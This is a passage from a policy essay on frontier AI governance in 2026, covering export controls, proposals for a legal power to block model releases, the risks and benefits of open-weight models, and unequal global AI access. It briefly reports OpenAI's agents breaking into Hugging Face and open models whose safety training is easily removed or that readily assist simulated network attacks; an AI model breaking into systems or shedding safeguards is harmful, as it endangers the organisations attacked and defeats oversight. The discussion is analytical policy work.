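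These controls may broaden. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. If Beijing required companies to get approval before publishing model weights, the rule would affect users everywhere, including the many foreign businesses that rely on Chinese open models.

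The United States also tries to limit what Chinese companies can build. Its controls on chip exports long had a gap, because Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing any. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of this gap on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Because the rule regulates the chips, BIS can rely on its established power over hardware and doesn't need to prove that renting out computing time is an export.

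The rule could have a large effect on Chinese models. The Business Times cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The effect will depend on enforcement, which requires BIS to find out who is renting chips through foreign companies and intermediaries.

### Lost trust among allies

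The order against Anthropic came just before leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met in France, and it made no exception for those countries' citizens. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes effects around the world. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer than American members to regain access to Mythos 5. A European hospital or power company that had built Mythos into its defences learned that it could lose the model within hours because of a dispute it had no part in.

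Allied governments have no formal role in Washington's reviews, and Axios could not establish whether any would count as a trusted partner under the August framework. Their most substantial response has been to build their own capacity, as Europe is doing with its gigafactories and new research laboratory. The EU had planned the gigafactories well before the June order, so the order can explain at most some of the urgency. But it gave supporters of these projects a recent example to cite, and no later assurance from Washington can fully remove the risk.

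### A legal power to block releases

Two days before the shutdown, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the government to have a power much like the one it was about to use. According to The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's proposal, qualified outside testers would examine frontier models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks arrive sooner. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft, and he also wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

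OpenAI's requests are similar but less specific about enforcement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), asks Congress for mandatory tests, independent assessments, stronger security and incident reports, but only for the handful of companies with the most capable systems. He wants governments to agree on safety standards that would determine when development should slow or stop, but he doesn't propose an agency that could block a particular model.

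Calls for limits on AI have grown since the summer. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By 1 December, OpenAI wanted limits on how powerful superintelligent AI could become, and Anthropic wanted frontier development to keep pace with safety measures (Euronews, *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI*, 2026).

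The main argument for a legal power is that a government can apply the same limit to every company, so no company loses out by being careful. Export controls are a poor substitute because they can't protect Americans from other Americans, and a voluntary scheme works only while companies cooperate or fear punishment. The comparison with aviation is imperfect, however, because aviation inspectors can draw on decades of crashes and agreed engineering tests, while AI companies were still drafting a common scale for jailbreaks in June. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. A law would therefore need to define how serious a danger must be before an agency can act.

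**Arbitrary decisions.** The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS did not need their agreement for its June letter. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argues that unexplained controls will make companies delay new models, since every model has flaws that need fixing. These are good objections to the June order, but weaker against a law with published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal. Amodei and many of the order's critics want much the same procedure.

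**Favouritism.** The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other. A president could also delay one company's release while approving a competitor in which he had invested, or demand changes to a model's political answers. The think tank still thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but with public disclosure, access to the courts for companies and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The three December bills only partly solve this problem, because they put the new regulator inside the department that sent the June letter.

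Regulation can also unintentionally favour large companies. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own dominance. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare small developers at first, but a start-up that reached the frontier would face the same tests with fewer lawyers and less money.

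**Users moving to foreign models.** Blocking an American model does the most good when no similar model is available elsewhere. If open models trail by four to seven months, as AISI found for hacking, a 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of a new American model's lead. Most customers would probably wait a month for a better product, but a longer or unpredictable ban would give customers, especially those abroad, a reason to switch. The remote-chip rule could reduce this problem by slowing Chinese developers.

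The emergency power in the House bill would cause less delay than approval before every release, because companies could launch first and the government would have to justify intervening. It could work for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off within hours, as Anthropic did, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

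## Downloadable weights: worldwide release that cannot be recalled

The lack of an off switch is only one way in which published weights differ from a hosted model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, describe five:

1. More people can use the model. A licence may exclude some users or uses, but the developer has little means of enforcing it.
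2. Users can change the model by training it further, and this can remove its safeguards.
3. Users can run it on their own machines, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to send private data to another company.
4. The developer cannot withdraw it.
5. The developer cannot see what people do with it.

Anyone can download the largest open models, but few people can run them at home. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T has 2.4 trillion weights, going by its name. At one byte each they take up 2,400 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes

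2,400 / 80 = 30 chips

Most people will therefore use such a model through a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these hosts to detect misuse. But a criminal could avoid this by renting chips from a general cloud provider and loading the model there.

The loss of control also has benefits. Users in any country can decide what a model may say and adapt it to needs that its developer ignores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire their hosted models. AISI itself needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

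### Weights, code, data and research

Most developers of these models publish much less than the phrase "open source", which people often use for them, suggests. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it. The developer can still keep the training data and training code secret.

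| What the developer publishes | What other people can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the finished model and adapt it |
| Training code | Repeat the training method, if they have data and chips |
| Training data | Trace biases to their source, and check whether the model saw test questions during training |
| Research | Use the ideas in models of their own |

In August 2026 Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium has gone further and published its model's weights, data and training code.

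### Bostrom on openness

Much of the theory about openness concerns the last row of the table. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible. He expected this to do good in the near term, because ideas cost almost nothing to copy and more people could use them. He was much less sure about the period just before superintelligence.

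His main worry is that openness makes the race closer. If every developer knows the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the leader's advantage shrinks. The leader is then less able to pause for safety work or to use a safe version that runs much more slowly than an unsafe one.

A closer race also makes it harder for one developer to keep all the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom considers this an advantage, but he notes that when everyone has the same ideas, computing power matters more, which favours governments and companies that are already rich. He adds that if advanced AI is only one discovery away, a small group could combine that discovery with what everyone else has published and win. He also doubts that many AI systems would keep any one of them in check, since systems built from the same published designs might share the same flaw.

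Only part of this analysis applies to weights. Publishing a model does spread its benefits and weaken monopoly, because people can use it without the developer's permission. It has less effect on the race, because a competitor that downloads a finished model gets its abilities and can train other models on its answers, but doesn't necessarily learn how to build a better one. The leading developer gains little from a model weaker than its own, but developers further behind gain more, so its lead over them may still shrink.

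Bostrom thinks developers should share safety techniques in any case, if they can do so without revealing much else. He also considers a policy of publishing early and stopping when AI becomes dangerous. This would avoid much of the harm openness could do to the race between AI developers, but a developer that can stop publishing at any time hasn't really committed to sharing the most valuable systems.

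### Marginal risk and the case for caution

Kapoor and colleagues judge open weights by their marginal risk, or added harm, compared with closed models and older tools such as search engines. Their test has six steps:

1. Threat: say who would do the harm, how, and with what resources.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Existing defences: establish what already prevents or limits it.
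4. Marginal risk: show what open models add, given those risks and defences.
5. New defences: ask how easily people could adapt, perhaps by using the same models.
6. Uncertainty: state the assumptions behind the answer.

The test can give very different results for different harms. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images, because people without special skill could use adapted models to make images of a particular person, often on an ordinary laptop. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found six too incomplete to show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't make those studies wrong.

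Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models will be too risky to publish, at least at first. They accept that open-source software has done far more good than harm, partly because volunteers find flaws and everyone installs the fix. They expect this to work less well for very capable AI, because flaws in a model take longer to study and are harder to fix, and people who want to exploit a flaw have no reason to install an update. Attackers can also remove safeguards or train a model to be more dangerous than it was when the developer tested it. Seger and colleagues recommend staged release and special access for researchers as ways to get some of the benefits of openness.

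The two papers disagree less about the facts than about what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues want critics to show added harm before they call for restrictions. Seger and colleagues want the risks examined before a release because nobody can reverse it. Their view is more persuasive for harms that could kill many people, because waiting for evidence might mean waiting for the disaster. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover unknown dangers or weigh a release's benefits against its risks.

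The choice of baseline can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose that each of ten open models makes a type of attack 10% more damaging than the previous one did. Each release looks like a small addition, but together they multiply the damage by

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would reveal this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day cannot show how much harm will follow, because users may keep modifying the model. It reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

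### Kimi K3.1 Pro and cyberattacks

The low estimate for hacking in 2024 was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that more capable models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. A test from December 2026 casts doubt on both assumptions. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese open-weight model from Moonshot with Anthropic's restricted model on simulated company networks that had protections such as real-time antivirus software.

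Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that, on one network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, but neither model completed AISI's most difficult test. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Kimi didn't refuse any task, and AISI didn't need to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

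How much risk Kimi adds depends on the comparison. Mythos 5 could already do roughly the same things, but only for vetted users, and its public version, Fable 5, has filters and monitoring. Earlier open models had no such limits but were weaker. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi's previous version scored 32.2% in July on tests where the best US models averaged 76.2%. The new version therefore probably gives unvetted attackers a substantial new ability. The test doesn't show how often they will succeed against real companies, whose staff may notice an intrusion and respond.

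Open models also help defenders. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares open and closed models on several stages of writing rules that detect intrusions. At every stage, the best open model scored within 0.04 of the best closed model on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical closed model was still better than the typical open one at most stages, so defenders would need to choose their open model carefully.

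The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a criminal group can. Papadatos seems right about small organisations, which may not have anyone to run the model or act on what it finds.

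### Biological weapons: weaker evidence

The evidence about biology is harder to interpret. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), US government testers put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 and several American models. GLM-5.2 answered more of them and gave more detail. But CAISI didn't measure whether the answers were correct or compare them with what a person could find online. The result shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards, which users can remove anyway once they have the weights, but it doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

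A randomised trial comes closer to measuring that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled steps in making a virus. One group had help from AI models and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

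Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested a risk specific to open weights, that an attacker could train a model further to make it more dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that they trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI placed below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it added at most a little to what other open models could do. Seger and colleagues had recommended this kind of assessment, although OpenAI was judging its own release.

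Both studies suggest that the open models of 2025 added little biological risk. But the studies are a poor guide to the risk from the open models of late 2026, which are much more capable than any model the trial participants used.

### How far open models trail

Closed models remain ahead of open ones. Several groups measure the gap in months by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

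Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Open models do worse in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures hacking ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
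|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best US open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Average of the leading models, early 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about images | Leading open models | About 7 months |

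The AISI figure is the 148 days between Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 on 9 June and Moonshot's publication of Kimi's weights on 4 November. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

A steady lag can still mean a growing difference in ability if progress speeds up. Mozilla estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At any moment, the closed models can therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of

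2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the doubling time fell by half while the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the factor would rise to about 3.

### What a few months can buy

If open models trail by *L* months, a developer that withholds its weights delays wide, unsupervised access to the model's abilities by about *L* months:

date of open equivalent ≈ date of closed release + L

For Mythos 5, the lag *L* was about five months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had turned off their safeguards against hacking. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model would do the same between April and July 2027. It could come a little sooner, because OpenAI had finished both models before AISI published the results.

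Publishing the weights immediately would remove this delay, so withholding them has value even if the ability eventually spreads. Defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws, replace old systems and practise recovering from attacks. But the usual 90 days for fixing a reported flaw take up much of it. If someone reports a flaw on the day a closed model comes out, a delay of 148 days leaves users 58 days to install the patch after the 90 days end, and a delay of 93 days leaves them three.

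The same delay would help less against biological weapons. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine needs trials and factories. Governments could use a few months to tighten checks on companies that make DNA to order, but this would help only if attackers needed those companies. If a future model made an attack cheap and nearly impossible to defend against, preparation would not be enough, and governments would have to keep every developer from publishing such a model. That would require the kind of international control that also concentrates power.

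### When the estimate fails

*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of test questions and finds that open models lag the frontier by four to six months on public sets, but by eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. These results suggest that public scores make open models look closer to the frontier than they are on unfamiliar work.

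The lag also changes between releases, which an average doesn't show. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had appeared. AISI warned in July that its estimate might not hold for sudden advances like those closed models had made in spring. Kimi has since reached the level of Mythos 5, but open developers may not match the next large advance as quickly.

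Withholding a model completely might delay others by more than *L* months. The measurements begin when a closed model reaches the public and other developers can start distilling its answers, which they can't do while the model stays inside the company. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a score privately well before they release the model, so defenders with early access could have more time than the public lag suggests. But a stolen or leaked copy could eliminate the delay.

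Above all, the calculation assumes that somebody will keep publishing strong models. If the developers closest to the frontier stopped, the lag would grow every day until another developer caught up. The US restrictions on renting chips abroad could also slow Chinese developers, even if they wanted to continue.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

Developers could publish stronger models more safely if users couldn't remove the safeguards. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. AISI says people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily.

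Some protections in open models are improving. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, which try to make a model obey instructions hidden in an email or document, and none succeeded. This resistance protects an honest user from an outside attacker, but it does not stop a user who wants to misuse the model and is free to change it.

A more promising method is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without lowering their performance on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to train the missing material back in, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The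 models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after pre-training.

Filtering has several limits. The models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. They were also far smaller than the leading open models, which may work out missing facts from related science. A developer that overlooks a category of dangerous text might have to repeat much of the training. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for writing and repairing it. Filtering also can't change models that people have already downloaded.

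AISI considers that no current method guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk. Filtering seems worthwhile for biology, where most users would never miss the excluded material, but it does not yet justify treating a model with dangerous abilities as safe to publish.

### Who publishes, and what governments allow

Few companies are consistently for or against open weights. Most American developers that publish a model keep a stronger one closed, while several Chinese developers publish their best. Epoch AI's data and later releases show the pattern:

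| Developer | Examples of open weights | Examples of closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3.1 Pro | |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5, GLM-5.2 | |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-V3.2, V4-Pro | |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8-2.4T | Qwen3-Max, Qwen 3.6 Plus |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.5 |
| Google (US) | Gemma 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Meta (US) | Llama 3.1 405B | Muse Spark |
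| Amazon (US) | Ergo | |
| Anthropic (US) | | Claude models |

Meta was one of the most prominent supporters of open models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own servers. This illustrates why Bostrom doubted commitments that a developer can reverse. Companies that publish weights often have another way to profit. Amazon, for example, sells the computing power needed to run a large model, so it can earn money from Ergo without charging for the model.

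The US government has so far favoured open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish them, partly so that other countries would build on American technology instead of Chinese. The testing framework of August 2026 does not cover open models. Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban during the summer and decided against it.

Banning only American open weights would currently do little for safety. The American model Ergo scored 323 on the index that Raschka uses, 14 points below China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone denied Ergo could download a stronger model. The ban would matter more if American open models took the lead, or if China also stopped its developers from releasing weights.

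China's government has supported open models too. In August 2025 its State Council called for a thriving open-source ecosystem as part of a plan to spread AI through the economy. The government's planned safety standards could still lead it to restrict the publication of models. For now, Moonshot's decisions affect when an ability becomes available to everyone more than any American policy does.

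## Access for countries that do not build frontier models

Most countries build no frontier models, so their people depend on what developers elsewhere, mainly in the United States and China, choose to release. When a developer opens a hosted model to the world, a clinic in Ghana can use it on the same day as a hospital in Boston, and nobody in Ghana has to pay to train it. If the developer admits only vetted users, the clinic gets nothing directly, though attackers with similar tools can still reach its computers. The value of a wide release also depends on how many people can use it.

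### Who uses AI, and what stops the rest

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison of AI use between countries, and *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers take anonymised data on the use of Microsoft's own products in 147 economies, adjust for differences in devices and internet access, and estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. The estimate counts someone who asked one question the same as someone who uses AI all day.

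The figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and, for the second quarter, from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The Global North is roughly the world's richer countries, and the Global South is the rest.

| Share of working-age people using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–June 2026 |
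|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

Microsoft warns that the divide between the North and the South is widening, and the gap in use did grow from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points in about a year. But use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the South has hardly fallen further behind in relative terms. At that pace, the South would reach the North's present level in a little under three years.

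A country doesn't need to build frontier models to use AI heavily. In the first quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates had the highest rate of AI use, at 70.1%, followed by Singapore at 63.4%. The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%. This is good evidence that wide release is valuable, at least to countries with money and fast internet.

Figures for single countries can be unreliable. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, contrasts a survey in which 97.5% of Kenya's online adults had used an AI tool in the past month with another report that puts Kenyan use at 8.7%. The survey leaves out everyone who is offline, but that can't explain the whole difference. If it did, only about 9% of Kenyan adults would be online (8.7 / 97.5), and far more are. The survey probably reached unusually keen users, or the other report missed many people, or both.

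Microsoft blames the divide mainly on missing basics:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| AI use, early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

A rough calculation shows how much internet access matters. AI users equal about 23% of the online population in the South (15.4 / 65.7) and 31% in the North (27.5 / 90.1). If the South had the North's internet access and the same 23% used AI, its overall rate would be

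0.234 × 90.1% ≈ 21%

which closes a little under half of the gap. The true effect would probably be smaller, because the people still offline tend to be poorer and to have had less schooling. No AI company's release policy would bring them online.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that language holds back AI use even after adjusting for income and internet access. Developers have more influence over how well their models handle a language than over either of those. On one standard test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, while the later GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. AI use rose by 34% in Japan and 43% in South Korea between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Better models are a plausible cause, though Japan also had new national policies in the same period. Developers have less commercial reason to improve their models in languages with fewer and poorer speakers.

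The effect of price is harder to separate from the other effects of low income. Anthropic found in 2025 that a country with 1% higher income per person tended to use Claude 0.7% more per working-age person. By that relationship, a country with half the income per person of another would use Claude about 38% less (0.5^0.7 ≈ 0.62). But richer countries also have better internet connections and more office jobs. Since many chatbots have a free version, price probably limits use of the strongest models more than use of AI in general.

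The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* concludes that developing economies can gain most from "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and needs. Using small AI makes these economies less dependent on the newest hosted model, but it increases their need for others to publish models that local firms are allowed to adapt.

### A tutor in Sierra Leone

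Google tested its Gemini chatbot in Sierra Leone, where many of these basics are weak. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 students, all 13 or older, in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that mostly asks students questions instead of giving them answers. The other classes had ordinary lessons. All the teachers took the same one-day training before they knew which classes would get Gemini.

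The trial ran from October to December 2025. Teachers in the chosen classes were to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total. They introduced each topic, students worked through it in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what it had learned. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, tested everyone before and after, and scored the tests without knowing who had used Gemini.

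After adjusting for earlier scores, students in the Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

Google equates the gain after 12 hours of lessons with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure is large partly because students there usually advance slowly. The comparison implies typical progress of only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. In the classes without Gemini, average scores barely moved over the whole trial.

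Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. The estimated effect was

0.250 + 0.195 × earlier score

with the earlier score in standard deviations from the average. A student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student one below gained about 0.06. Gender and reading ability made no clear difference.

The results also varied by grade, though this breakdown appears only in the appendix. Grade 8 classes gained 0.35 standard deviations, while grade 7 classes did slightly worse with Gemini than without it (−0.08). Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, so this is weak evidence of harm, but the headline figure still averages a gain for older students with no gain for younger ones.

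A school that received only free Gemini accounts could not count on the same result. Each school in the trial also got training, prepared devices and a full-time monitor who charged the tablets and dealt with technical problems. Nine teachers in the focus groups still complained about internet or power failures. Students used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, more than the researchers had asked for, whereas Google notes that voluntary take-up of new tools often stays near 5%. The ordinary classes had no tablets and did not do the kind of pair work used in the Gemini classes, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the model itself. Google was also judging its own product, although it registered its plan in advance and reported that weaker students benefited only slightly.

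### Exclusion by country and by owner

Other people have the internet connection and skills to use a frontier model but lack the developer's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of places they serve, and both lists have left out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking developers in China and other unlisted places who had been using its models through its API.

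Anthropic went further in September 2025, when its new terms barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a place Anthropic doesn't serve, wherever the customer itself operates. A Kenyan phone company with a Chinese majority owner would lose access even if all its staff and customers were Kenyan. Anthropic's main reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies could use Claude to serve the Chinese military or to train competing models by distillation.

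Developers also exclude places whose regulations they dislike. Meta's April 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models gave no rights to people or companies based in the European Union, although Europeans could use products that others had built with the models. Meta had earlier complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

The security argument is reasonable for a company that a hostile government could direct, but much weaker for a student or a small clinic, and excluding whole countries treats them all alike. Exclusion may not reduce AI use by much, and may mainly change whose AI people use, because they can turn to Chinese services, open weights or connections that hide their location. Microsoft counts Iran and Russia among the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest, at 31% and 25% since the first half of 2025. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative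 AI* (2026) notes that these estimates are less certain than most because Microsoft has limited coverage in both countries.

### Four forms of benefit sharing

Benefit sharing means giving countries outside an AI project part of its profits, services or technology. The main forms differ most in what the recipient keeps if relations with the supplier break down.

| Form | What the recipient controls | What the supplier can withdraw |
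|---|---|---|
| Cheap hosted access | What it uses the model for, within the supplier's rules | Everything, within hours |
| Computing power | Which models to run, if the chips are on its own soil | Future chips, repairs and support; all of it if the chips are abroad |
| A share of profits | How to spend the money | Future payments |
| Technology transfer | The weights or methods it receives | Later versions and further help |

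**Cheap hosted access** reaches people fastest. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its low-cost subscription. Such an offer also wins customers, and the company can end it once they rely on the product. The supplier controls the model's behaviour too. Six weeks into the nine-week Sierra Leone trial, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro under its normal schedule. The schools had no say in the change, though it may well have helped.

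Computing power gives a country more independence if it can supply the electricity and engineers. The US government allowed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Both countries are rich, and a country where one person in nine has no electricity would struggle to use the same chips even if they were free.

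**A share of profits** is the most flexible form, and it spreads no dangerous technology. It could pay for power lines and teachers, which many countries need more than they need another chatbot. MacAskill's treaty would reserve 10% of its project's equity for countries that stay out of frontier training. Suppose that such a project made $500 billion a year and paid all of it out to shareholders. Divided among 6 billion people, the 10% share would come to

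$50 billion / 6 billion ≈ $8 each

This form would change most people's lives only if profits were far larger than any company earns today. Promises about profits are also easy to make before there are any. Actual shares are safer because taking them back would mean confiscating property.

**Technology transfer** is the hardest form of access to reverse, for the same reasons that an open-weight release is hard to reverse. It could also include the training methods and practical help that open releases usually leave out.

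Any measure that protects a recipient country from being cut off also stops the supplier from responding to misuse. The two sides could divide the risk, for example by combining hosted access to the strongest model with local copies of weaker ones, which could keep hospitals and schools running if the hosted service stopped.

### The Frontier AI Collaborative and what followed

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, set out an influential early plan for sharing access. It proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy, fund or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries the market serves badly. Its precedents include Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear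 fuel bank, a reserve for countries that lose their normal supply.

Ho and colleagues give three reasons why companies might not provide this access on their own. Their systems may not suit a country's languages or values, their prices may be too high, and they may refuse the deeper access that some useful applications need. A Collaborative could negotiate on all three. It could also pay for education and infrastructure, and the Sierra Leone trial suggests that these would matter at least as much as the models.

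They were unsure their proposal would work. The obstacles for poorer countries "run much deeper than access alone", so other kinds of aid might do more good for the same money. The most capable systems are also useful for attacks, and distributing them widely would make them harder to contain. The Collaborative might have to exclude governments likely to misuse AI, or admit only those that accepted common safety rules.

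Since then, governments have agreed more on discussing access than on funding it. A UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. These are closer to another of Ho and colleagues' proposals, a commission to build expert agreement. By July 2026 a UN panel had warned that AI's uneven spread could worsen inequality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026).

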